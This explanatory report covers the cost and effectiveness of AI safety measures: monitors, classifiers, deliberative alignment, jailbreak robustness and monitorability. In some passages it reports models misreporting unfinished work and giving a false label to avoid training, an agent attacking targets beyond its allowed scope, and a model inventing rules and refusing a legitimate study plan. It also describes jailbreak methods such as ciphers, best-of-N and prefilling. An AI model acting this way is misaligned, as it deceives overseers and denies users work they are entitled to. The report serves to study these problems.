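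Customers originally paid for the classifier's tokens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped charging for them on several subscription plans in August 2026. The change did not reduce the computation each check needs.

### Which hidden reasoning providers screen

Providers screen at least some hidden reasoning, according to their documents. In 2025, Anthropic's safety systems checked the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers received flagged passages in encrypted form, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes. The customer's software could send them back with the next request so that Claude could continue without losing its context. Claude 4 models do not return such passages, but Anthropic may still screen their thinking.

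OpenAI's misbehavior monitor for Astra reads the chain of thought together with the inputs, outputs and actions. It covers Astra's tool use in ChatGPT, in the coding agent Codex and through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's developer interfaces. It does not cover the Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these, but it can't link them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

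A separate system looks for misuse by people. OpenAI describes it as monitoring prompts and generated responses, without mentioning the chain of thought. As in the Safety Reasoner setup described earlier, a reasoning model judges only the conversations that a fast topic classifier flags. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's activations as it generates a response. If they detect a dangerous pattern, the service pauses the stream while another check determines whether to block the answer or resume it. Only users whose conversations trigger these classifiers face this delay.

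### Wrong flags in long tasks

The chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of calls in a long task, as it does with repeated checks of one streamed answer. Anthropic's probe-based filter flagged 0.05% of live requests. If all of those flags were independent mistakes, an agent making 200 calls would have a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9995^200) of being interrupted at least once.

The errors are not independent here either, because successive calls share a topic and most of their text. Suppose 5% of tasks are about subjects such as virology or computer security, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the calls in these tasks and none in the others. Overall, it still wrongly flags 0.05% of calls. With 200 calls per task, the filter interrupts 87% of the sensitive tasks but only 4.3% of all tasks. Fewer users are interrupted than if the errors were independent, but those users are interrupted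 repeatedly.

The rate at which filters wrongly block ordinary requests may also underestimate the rate for agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may wrongly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks.

Companies have published a few figures on the share of sessions in which a safety filter intervenes. When a safety classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions in auto mode include at least one blocked action. Both figures count correct flags as well as mistaken ones.

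Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 10% over 26 harmless calls and 55% over 200. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, which would interrupt almost every long task. The second stage removes most of these errors by reasoning about each flagged action, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

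The threshold for stopping a task also affects how often a monitor interrupts work. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor graded the results for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4. No task received a 4, 0.063% received a 3, and 13.6% received a 1 or 2. Many of the low grades may have been correct, since they cover behavior such as overstating success. But stopping the agent at any grade above 0 would have interrupted about one task in seven.

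### What an interruption costs

Suppose the 200 calls take three minutes each, or ten hours in total, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged. The time lost depends on what happens after a flag.

| After a wrong flag | Average loss per interrupted task | Average loss over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts again from the beginning | about 5 hours | 28 minutes |
| The task resumes from a copy saved every hour | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
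| The agent repeats one step | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |

The filter makes the same number of mistakes in each row, but the loss in the first row is more than 90 times the loss in the last.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually loses only one step. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions, or ends the process if no user is present. With Astra, a user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but a conversation stopped through the API can't resume.

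Asking a person to approve every action also interrupts the work, and it may catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

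### What the reasoning reveals

A model's action can look the same whether it was a mistake or deliberate. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its reasoning might show whether it lacked the ability or held back, even when its answers don't.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. It reports that a monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the thinking acknowledged a hint's influence. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would miss more than 90%. Reading the thinking doesn't reveal everything, because 11.8% of cases contained no acknowledgement in either place. In 0.5% of cases, only the answer mentioned the hint.

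*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects examples from published evaluations of more capable models. In some, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized in its reasoning that the tools it needed were unavailable, but its final response presented unverified work as finished. In another, Claude Mythos Preview identified the correct label but returned "compliant" instead. It stated only in its reasoning, not in its answer, that it expected developers to use the true label to train against behavior it valued.

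The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar evidence in simulated hacking exercises with Astra. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of the runs, Astra's reasoning considered the limits of the task every time, so these attacks were not simple oversights. The reasoning also frequently mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether Astra would do the same on a real network.

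### How much detection improves

OpenAI compared three monitors on a range of tasks. One saw the chain of thought, one saw only actions and outputs, and one saw everything. OpenAI scored them with a measure that combines two rates:

score = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The two monitors that could read the reasoning scored substantially higher than the one that could see only actions, and scores generally rose as the reasoning grew longer.

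How much the reasoning helps a monitor depends on the model. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall difference arose because Astra often wrote little or no reasoning. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the gap nearly disappeared in several tests but remained in two. Shorter reasoning saves thinking tokens but can remove evidence that a monitor needs.

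When OpenAI instructed the models to carry out sabotage and conceal it, monitors that saw the actions caught far more than monitors that read only the reasoning. A monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI says many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough without the reasoning.

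A model's reasoning is weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tests this by telling models to follow instructions about the style or content of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a similar ability and treats it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These tests measure an ability and don't show that Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1 hides its reasoning in normal use.

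### When reading the reasoning misleads a monitor

Reasoning can also lead a monitor to accept a bad answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes an experiment in which a monitor judged answers against a written set of principles, once with the chain of thought and once without. In some cases, the monitor correctly flagged the answer alone but accepted it after reading the model's justification. This is a particular concern with small monitors, because providers usually use monitors much smaller than the model being checked. Stronger monitors sometimes made the same mistake.

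Because of this risk, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from transcripts before auto mode's classifier reads them. When Anthropic included the prose and command results, the classifier did worse on the set of real dangerous actions. The test added both at once and had only 52 cases, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the agent's prose. Anthropic considers action monitoring and reasoning monitoring complementary because each can catch cases the other misses.

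### What the reading costs

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitoring model in its comparison of monitors. At that model's launch prices, reading the question and answer from the billing example would cost 0.75 cents, or 4.75 cents with the 8,000 thinking tokens included. Writing 1,000 tokens before the verdict would add 3 cents in either case, bringing the total to 3.75 cents without the model's thinking and 7.75 cents with it. These totals are 14% and 30% of the 26-cent price of the answer. OpenAI ran its monitor at a high reasoning setting, so it may have written much more than 1,000 tokens.

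These are customer prices, and the provider's own cost could be far lower. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no figure for the compute that live monitoring of Astra takes. The 8-billion-parameter guard in the earlier example would read the same text using 16% of the main model's computation, but a model's justifications are more likely to mislead a small monitor like this one. A cascade could send only suspicious cases to a larger monitor, but it would still miss any case in which the reasoning convinced the small monitor that nothing was wrong.

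## Models that reason about safety themselves

A reasoning model can do part of a filter's work in its own thinking. In December 2024, OpenAI announced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and apply it before answering. The method needs no second model, but it uses thinking tokens and leaves the decision to the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

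### Deliberative alignment, step by step

In earlier safety training, developers used a written policy only to label or rank example answers. The model never saw the policy and had to infer the rules from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related requests with the relevant part of the policy in its prompt. It writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that also sees the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
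3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. To reproduce reasoning that cites a policy it can't see, the model has to learn what the policy says.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests, and the judge, which still sees the policy, provides the reward.

No person has to write or label the answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asked in a simple letter cipher for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and identified the attempt to trick it. It then refused.

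### Early results and later models

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set of harmful requests, safe responses | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic real conversations, safe responses | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48% | 96% |
| Harmful requests with images, safe responses | 99% | 96% |

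On text, o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests, so it wasn't simply stricter. With images, it answered twice as many harmless requests, but its share of unsafe responses rose from 1% to 4%. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the policy.

A model can also recall a learned policy incorrectly. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 102,000 responses that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, gave to artificial prompts. In 91 of them (0.09%), the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, it refused to write a study plan for a university application because it had concluded that this would count as cheating.

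These results are two years old, but the method has remained in use. OpenAI used it for o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and wrote that October that its main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly. Anthropic has tried a related approach, training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary text rather than example conversations. It reports that this improved the model's behavior and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

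### Policy in the prompt or in the weights

OpenAI presents deliberative alignment as a way to make answers safer, but it also changes their cost. A policy in the prompt adds input tokens to every request. A learned policy adds none, but the model spends thinking tokens recalling and applying it. The two cost the same when

extra thinking tokens = policy tokens × input price ÷ output price

The table uses GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

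| Way of supplying the policy | Added price per request | Thinking tokens for the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens in the prompt, full price | 2.5 cents | 833 |
| 5,000 tokens in the prompt, cached | 0.25 cents | 83 |
| Learned in training, 200 extra thinking tokens | 0.6 cents | 200 |

At full price, the policy in the prompt costs four times as much as the 200 thinking tokens. With caching, it costs less than half as much as those tokens. The two cost the same when the cached price is 24% of the normal one. All three amounts are small next to the 26-cent answer in the earlier billing example, since 0.6 cents is about 2% of 26 cents.

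This comparison is biased toward the cached prompt. A model given the policy in its prompt still has to work out how it applies, so it may write many of the same 200 tokens. The prompt also costs 0.25 cents on every request, while a trained model could recall the policy only for sensitive ones. If the trained model writes 200 tokens each time it does so, the learned policy is cheaper as long as fewer than 42% of requests need it.

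Models don't always save tokens this way. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of reasoning from OpenAI's o1 family. The task was to multiply 66 by 53 and ignore some planted text, and the model began by recalling the company's policies.

The provider's computation differs from the customer's price. By the 2N rule, reading 5,000 policy tokens without a cache takes 25 times as much arithmetic as writing 200 thinking tokens. Caching the policy removes nearly all of the arithmetic for reading it, but not the memory reads. In the billing example, including the policy in the prompt raises the number of cache entries read from about 45 million to 87 million, while adding 200 thinking tokens raises it to only 46.5 million. If all users share the same policy, serving software can reduce this difference by reading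 the policy once for the whole batch.

The learned policy causes a longer delay. Generating 200 thinking tokens at 40 tokens a second takes five seconds, while a cached policy adds almost no wait before the model starts generating.

Changing the rules is also slower, because the developer has to retrain the model, as with an ordinary classifier. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its main models learn their policies in training, while Safety Reasoner reads its policy at run time. A provider can also combine the two in one model, training it on the stable rules and putting only recent changes in the prompt. A 500-token update costs 0.25 cents at full price, the same as the whole cached policy.

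### Thinking time and resistance to misuse

If a model applies its policy by reasoning, more reasoning might make the model harder to misuse. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025. They had the models reason more, without training them against the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

Many of the tests used artificial tasks with only one right answer. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. An attacker could write anything between the markers to try to make the model output 42, or the right answer plus one. Other tests used known jailbreaks or instructions planted in a web page. In one, a second model rewrote its attack after each failure, up to 25 times.

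On the artificial tasks, attacks usually succeeded less often as thinking increased, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest levels. The same happened with the planted web instructions. In a few cases, a little thinking made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions. The charts show computation on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI's earlier o1 charts did.

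OpenAI also hired 40 people to attack o1-preview at five thinking levels, without telling them which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The team then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
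| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, chance would typically shift each average by about a fifth, so the three middle levels can't be told apart. For prompts found at other levels, nearly all the improvement had appeared by level 3.

More thinking didn't help when the policy was unclear. The models usually refused to explain how to plagiarize without getting caught, but they sometimes gave an overview when asked how people had plagiarized in the past. The automatic grader counted this as a violation, although much of it was harmless. In tests of this kind, the attacking model needed only a few attempts, however much the target model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's policy. The same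 problem would arise in real use, because many questions have both harmless and harmful purposes, and a model can't resolve ambiguities in the policy by reasoning.

Attackers can also interfere with the model's thinking. A "think less" attack gets the model to answer quickly, and it worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. Another approach does the opposite and traps the model in unproductive reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Here too, the length may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. A provider can at least monitor the number of thinking tokens and flag unusual cases.

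### Later tests with less encouraging results

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer thinking helped the models ignore instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. But longer thinking made almost no difference to whether models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget. This fits OpenAI's results, because an instruction to ignore part of a document is clear, while harmfulness is often a matter of judgment.

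Wu and colleagues also found that longer thinking made results worse when they judged the thinking text instead of the answer. A longer chain has more chances to contain something harmful or secret. In the test with planted instructions, the share of cases where one model's thinking stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20% as the thinking budget grew. This matters most where users can read the thinking, as they can with open models. Hiding it doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it thinks, because a bad step may have consequences before the model answers.

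The protection also depends on how well the model already resisted attacks. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that more computation helped image-reading models that had already been trained to resist altered images, but did little for those that had not. They also point out that in OpenAI's test with such images, the largest amount of thinking lowered the success rate of attacks only from 46% to 39%.

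The thinking may have no effect on whether the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A linear probe on the first thinking token, before any visible reasoning, predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut off the reasoning after its first fifth and generated several answers from that point, the answers were nearly always consistent in whether they refused.

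An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are easy to judge. Ri and colleagues therefore compared each model with thinking on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, three of the models complied more often with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. If this holds for larger models, much of the reasoning about whether to refuse adds to serving cost without changing the outcome, though it may improve the content of an answer.

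Other comparisons seem to favor thinking but are hard to interpret. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, ranks 32 models by how often attacks succeed, and the three safest, including GPT-OSS-20B, are reasoning models. The ranking doesn't count wrong refusals, so a model that refuses more of everything ranks higher. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmful responses to 1.55% of harmful requests in its standard mode and 0.94% with extended thinking. For its predecessor, Opus 4, the rates were 3.12% and 2.33%. For both models, the error ranges of the two modes overlap.

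Even if the benefit is real, using extra thinking as a defense on every request is expensive. Another 8,000 thinking tokens would add 24 cents to the 26-cent answer, and every customer would pay it even though only a few are attackers. A provider can avoid most of this cost by raising the thinking level only for risky requests, but it needs a classifier to find them.

### What safety training does to reasoning scores

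Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this on s1.1-32B, a newer version of the s1 model described earlier. They trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with responses. In the first set, each response was a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal. The second set, from the SafeChain collection, contained long reasoning. The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, and the table's last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

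| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving it below the model's level before reasoning training. Long safety reasoning lowered accuracy by 7 points, from 63.4% to 56.3%, and removed only about half of the harmful answers. If answers stay the same length, that 7-point drop raises the cost of each correct answer by 13%.

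The loss varied between models. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost one point on GPQA with SafeChain, or two questions out of 198, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the R1 imitator lost so little because SafeChain's reasoning also came from an R1 model, so the training hardly changed how it reasoned. Deliberative alignment has the same advantage, since the model being trained writes its own examples.

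These experiments are a harsh test because the training consisted entirely of harmful questions, with no mathematics or science to preserve the model's other abilities. A model trained to think briefly about all of them may learn to do the same with other questions. A company would normally mix safety examples with other tasks, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training.

Later work has tried to keep the loss small. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several methods, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance than longer reasoning, so the poor result with short refusals may come from their fixed wording rather than their length. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to moderately difficult examples, with rewards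 that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

### Which filters the model can replace

A model that reasons about its policy can take over much of the judgment about individual requests. It can recognize a disguised request after decoding it and tell a harmless question from a dangerous one that uses the same words. A provider may therefore not need a large guard model to read every exchange and write out its reasons. How much compute this could save depends on the filter. Safety Reasoner used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, while Anthropic's probe-based design adds roughly 1%. The 200 thinking tokens in the example above are about 2% of the tokens the model processes, so reasoning about the policy can take more compute than the filters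 that use the least.

A model's own safety reasoning can't replace a separate check that fails independently of it. If the model answers 8% of difficult harmful requests, as o1 did in OpenAI's test, and a filter independently misses 10% of those answers, only 0.8% of the requests get a harmful answer. The figure would be higher if the same tricks worked on both, but a filter that isn't given the attacker's arguments, or that reads activations instead of text, is less likely to make the same mistake as the model.

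Outside safeguards can add a lot to a model's own resistance to attack. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, 31.5% of attempts to hijack the agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Newer models also resist attacks better on their own. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2% of attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts.

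A model with access to only one conversation can't detect that a customer has spread a dangerous project over many accounts. It also can't apply a rule the company wrote after training unless someone adds the rule to the prompt. According to the Huawei study, services that let users write the beginning of the model's answer also pose a risk, because that text can take the model past the point where it would have refused. An output filter still works in that case.

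Deliberative alignment also assumes that the model is trying to follow the policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers it a good way to prevent mistakes within written rules, but argues that if the model's aims are wrong, better reasoning only helps it pursue them. A provider worried about that needs a monitor outside the model. OpenAI kept separate moderation models for the worst content when it released o1, and now also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior.

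## Which alignment choices raise or lower the cost of serving

Alignment can also make serving far cheaper by letting a smaller model replace a larger one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, into InstructGPT by training it on the preferences of about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

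By the 2N rule, the small model needs 2.6 billion operations per token and the large one 350 billion, so people got answers they liked better for less than 1% of the computation. Alignment training for the largest InstructGPT model took 1.8% of the computation used to train GPT-3. If all of that alignment computation were counted against the small model, the savings per token would offset it after about 16 billion tokens, or 32 million answers of 500 tokens.

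Providers can't repeat the saving from InstructGPT's training, because chatbots are now routinely trained this way. The contractors judged how well each answer served the request, and a small model can do well on that measure without knowing as much as a large one. InstructGPT also generally followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, so the study can't show what refusals cost.

### What an alignment tax consists of

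*The case for a negative alignment tax* defines an alignment tax as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This cost can include a one-time expense, an expense per request and lost sales. For most of OpenAI's customers, InstructGPT's alignment tax was negative.

The one-time cost of alignment covers training, human feedback and researchers' time. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, roughly guesses that this cost came to 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost, several times the share for computation alone. The work also took about nine months, during which OpenAI could not sell the finished model, but later models needed about three months.

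Having more users spreads out the other costs of alignment, but not the extra cost of serving each request. Leike measures this "alignment tax" as the extra inference compute an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but that counts all four answers. Only three are extra, so by Leike's definition the tax is 30%.

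Providers lose sales when customers leave because the model refuses too much, answers too slowly or comes with conditions they can't accept. A measure that uses almost no computation can still be expensive if it drives customers away.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Monitors catch more when they can read a model's reasoning, but reasoning they can't read may be cheaper to serve. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language slightly lowered R1's performance. Guard models that reasoned in internal states ran about 13 times as fast as one that wrote out its reasons, with nearly the same accuracy. If a general model got the same speedup on the 8,000 thinking tokens in the billing example, their price would fall from 24 cents to under 2 cents, but monitors would have no text to read. Guard models only choose labels, however, so these results don't show that the method would work for a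 long proof or program.

Model size also affects how easy a model is to monitor. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute differed by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several effort settings. When a large model at low effort and a smaller one at higher effort were about equally capable, the smaller one was easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that a larger model can do more of its thinking inside each forward pass, where it leaves no text.

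OpenAI calls the price of choosing the smaller model a *monitorability tax*, but it uses the term for two different amounts. One is the extra inference compute the smaller model needs to reach the same capability. The other is the small loss of capability compared with spending that extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model. By the 2N rule, the first amount follows from

small model's compute ÷ large model's compute = ratio of parameters × ratio of tokens

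Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and one with 10 billion needs 15,000. The smaller model generates 7.5 times as many tokens, each with a fifth of the computation, so it uses 50% more computation in total. If both generate 40 tokens a second, the smaller model takes more than six minutes and the larger one takes 50 seconds. Smaller models can usually generate tokens faster, but even at five times the speed, this one would take 75 seconds.

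OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison. It also trained each model only once and tested capability on the same kinds of tasks it used in training. The results support a general tradeoff between compute and readability, but they don't give a reliable percentage for the tax.

Some ways of saving tokens make monitoring harder. Limiting or penalizing length can lead a model to write down less of its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's short reasoning gave monitors less information. Allowing longer reasoning in training may not solve this problem. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that allowing longer texts in training may reduce this gain even when performance improves.

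A provider can also pay for extra readability only when it needs it. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about the follow-up helped more than its reply did. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, a follow-up that produces 500 tokens would add about 2 cents to the 26-cent answer. Asking it in one conversation out of 100 would raise the average price by less than 0.1%.

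### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

A provider can keep most conversations on a fast model and send sensitive ones to a slower reasoning model. Averaged over all conversations,

added price = share sent × (price of the reasoned answer − price of the quick answer)

In the billing example, the quick answer costs 2 cents and the reasoned one 26. Sending 1% of conversations to the reasoning model adds 0.24 cents to the average cost, or 12% of the quick answer's price. If 500 thinking tokens are enough, the added cost falls to 0.015 cents, or less than 1%, and the wait falls from 200 seconds to about 12. Only people whose conversations the router selects have to wait, including those it selects by mistake.

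When Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers block a request, the company sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The customer gets a lower-quality answer as a result. Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card that the model scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in areas where the classifiers trigger, and is broadly comparable elsewhere to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

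Switching models partway through a conversation also takes computation, because the new model can't use the old one's KV cache and has to read the whole history again. For a coding agent with a 100,000-token history, that costs 50 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, compared with 5 cents if the first model had continued from its cache.

A more cautious classifier blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Many paying customers use the model for this work, so the extra caution costs Anthropic mostly in lost sales.

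### Refusing outright or answering in part

An outright refusal takes the least computation of any answer. At the same launch prices, refusing a 1,000-token question in 50 tokens costs 0.65 cents, while a 500-token answer that covers only the safe part costs 2 cents. A reasoning model may think before either response, which reduces the percentage difference.

The refusal saves money only if the user gives up. A user who rephrases the question and then gets a 500-token answer has used 2.65 cents' worth of tokens. If a share q of refused users does this, refusing is cheaper on average as long as

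0.65 + 2q < 2

which means that fewer than about two thirds of them try again. Token costs alone therefore favor refusals slightly. The commercial case for a partial answer is that a user with a legitimate purpose gets some help and has less reason to go to a competitor.

Leike gives an example from image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with more conservative safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the competitors. As Leike points out, the products also differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not have been the cause.

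Partial answers carry a risk that refusals don't, because the model has to judge which details are safe every time and an attacker can collect details from several answers. But refusals have a weakness too. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes, an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request until one succeeds. At 0.65 cents each, 300 refusals cost less than $2, which won't deter an attacker.

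### Rewarding long answers

Preference training can teach a model to write more than its users need. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The likely answer is that the pumpkin explodes, but the model took nearly 100 words to say that nobody could predict the result, list the factors involved and give several possible outcomes. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, which may have led the contractors to favor hedging in general.

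A ten-word reply would have taken about a tenth of the output tokens. Doubling the 500-token visible answer in the billing example adds 1.5 cents. That raises the price of the quick answer by 75%, but the price of the answer with 8,000 thinking tokens by only 6%. Shortening the visible answer therefore saves a larger share of the price on models that don't reason at length.

A provider that charges by the token earns more from a long answer, while one that charges a flat monthly fee absorbs the cost. Ouyang and colleagues believed that collecting training examples where the model hedges too much could greatly reduce the hedging. This would make the model more helpful and cheaper to run. A plain penalty on length could remove warnings that users need, for example in medical advice.

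### Keeping customer data to catch misuse

Some attacks are visible only across many conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A monitor needs a record of both conversations to connect them.

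Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their prompts and answers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for these customers. Anthropic said its staff could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing for it to be opened.

Storing the text costs very little. At four characters per token, a million conversations of 9,500 tokens take up about 38 gigabytes. If cloud storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for 30 days costs about a dollar. Customers would pay $260,000 for the answers at the price in the billing example.

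Scanning the text can take much more computation. In the earlier example, a guard with 8 billion parameters used 16% as much computation as the main model to read everything once. If it reread the past 30 days of traffic every day, it would need nearly five times as much as the main model. A practical system would probably compare short labels or scores instead.

The larger cost was lost sales. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the foundation's private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

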